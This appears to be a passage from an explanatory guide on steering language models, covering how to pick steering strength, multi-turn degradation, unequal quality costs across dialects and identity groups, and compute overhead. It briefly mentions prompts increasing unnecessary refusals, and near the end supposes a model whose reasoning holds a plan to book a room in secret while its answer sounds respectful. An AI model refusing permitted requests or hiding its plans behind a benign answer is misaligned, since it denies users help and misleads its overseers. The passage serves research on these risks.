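1. Generate answers at several strengths, including zero with the steering program running.
2. Plot the value score against quality, and look at both for each answer.
3. Repeat the test on harmless questions, such as the care home's visiting hours.
4. Steer in the opposite direction too, and choose a separate strength for it.
5. Stop before quality drops sharply, then check the chosen strength on new questions and in full conversations.

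The drop can be sudden. Liscio and colleagues tested three strengths of activation steering, with the user favoring the same value:

| Model | Strengths | Coherence, toward self-direction | Coherence, toward security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2, 3, 5 | 87.5, 87.7, 89.5 | 45.7, 25.0, 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3, 4, 5 | 92.4, 91.0, 69.4 | 90.3, 28.5, 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3, 4, 5 | 92.8, 92.5, 89.8 | 92.7, 79.3, 15.4 |

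For Llama 3.1 8B, text about security stayed readable at a steering strength of 3 but not at 4. Raising the strength from 4 to 5 cut coherence by more than half but hardly moved the model further toward security. Testing strengths between 3 and 4 might find a better setting, but the researchers report that their weakest settings for the Llama models had little effect on values.

To compare methods whose strengths are measured on different scales, Li and colleagues adjust each method until it lowers MMLU accuracy by about the same amount, then compare how well the model follows its instructions. The same approach would work for comparing an expert pair with a pair of prompts, if both were adjusted to reduce coherence on harmless questions by about the same amount.

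A steering strength that works in the first turn may fail later. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) chose every method's settings from first answers, then continued the conversations for 20 turns with Qwen3-8B. The share of answers that were both fluent and on target fell from 36% to 10% for contrastive activation addition, mainly because of repetitive loops, from 91% to 71% for a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% for the paper's own method. The test covered only five concepts.

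### Unequal costs between groups

An average can also hide damage that falls mostly on some users. In 2021, Xu and colleagues tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 on harmless tweets. They measured how well the steered model predicted human-written tweets, rather than scoring the model's own text with a reference model. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 (0.74 nats per token) on tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 (1.46 nats per token) on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

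Stronger steering with GeDi widened the perplexity gap between dialects. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned versions of the same tweets, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as steering strength increased. Human raters also chose GeDi's text as more on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African American English as when it was in White-aligned English.

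Xu and colleagues attribute the gap between dialects to biased toxicity labels. Part of the gap may also come from a mismatch between the steering data, which came from online comments, and the tweets used for testing. That mismatch may have hurt one dialect more than the other.

Welbl and colleagues found similar effects when they filtered training data. Their original model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but the model trained on filtered data predicted text about the women less well than text about the men. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering most harmed predictions of text about Hispanic Americans, even though the original model had predicted that text best.

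Filtering can also make toxicity scores less reliable for the texts that remain. After strong detoxification, Perspective API still rated some texts as very toxic, but people judged most of them harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further would mainly have removed harmless mentions of the word.

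Welbl and colleagues also prove that a filter can almost silence a subject without much effect on the average loss, the number of nats per token by which a model fails to predict a text. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most:

−log(ε) / *n*

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of texts about gay couples and accepts all other texts. The steered model would almost never write about gay couples, but its loss on a 100-token text about one would rise by at most 4.6 / 100, or 0.046 nats per token. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore weak evidence that steering treats them equally.

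These studies used models from 2021 or earlier, and few newer studies test whether steering lowers quality more for some users than for others. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 27 papers on steering without training. Only two tested bias, and a test for biased answers wouldn't necessarily show whether quality falls unequally. An advice service could check this directly by asking the same care-home questions in different dialects, or about a father with a husband instead of a wife, and comparing coherence at each alpha.

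Si and colleagues also tested eight methods themselves, on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Methods that act during or after decoding improved safety and truthfulness modestly, usually with little loss of usefulness. Changes to activations or weights improved truthfulness and reduced bias more, but often made the model less useful. Prompts tended to reduce unsafe answers but could increase unnecessary refusals. The decoding methods may have preserved usefulness partly because they changed little.

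### Running cost

Steering also takes extra computation, and the amount differs greatly between methods:

| Method | Work per token |
|---|---|
| Blocklist or word bonus | One run of the base model |
| Expert and anti-expert | One run of the base model and one of each small model |
| Two contrasting prompts | Two or three runs of the base model |
| Classifier on the top 20 tokens | One run of the base model and 20 classifier scores |
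| Looking 32 tokens ahead for ten candidates | One run of the base model and up to 320 more |
| PPLM | Repeated runs and gradient calculations, for three to ten updates |

A run takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so adding two 7-billion-parameter models to a 70-billion-parameter one adds about 20% more arithmetic, while adding a second prompt to the large model doubles it. Actual running times can differ from these ratios. The two contexts in the method from Bi and colleagues can run in parallel, whereas SecDecoding's two small models slowed Llama 3 70B far more than expected from their size. Each additional context also needs its own memory for the conversation, which grows with every turn.

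Only 8 of the 27 papers that Si and colleagues reviewed reported running time, and even fewer reported memory use, so developers often have to measure both themselves.

When a model reasons before answering, steering the reasoning as well as the answer adds computation and divergence. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 200-token answer. Using two prompts throughout takes 10,400 runs of the model, compared with 5,400 for steering only the answer. At 0.05 nats per token, it would also raise the total divergence from 10 to 260 nats.

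Steering only the answer is also risky, because the reasoning might already contain a plan to book the room in secret, and the decoder would then have to write a respectful answer around that plan. Researchers have hardly tested either option. *Accept or Repair* (2026), a study of contrastive decoding, used Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode turned off. A useful experiment would steer the reasoning alone, the answer alone, or both, and check whether the final advice still matches the reasoning.
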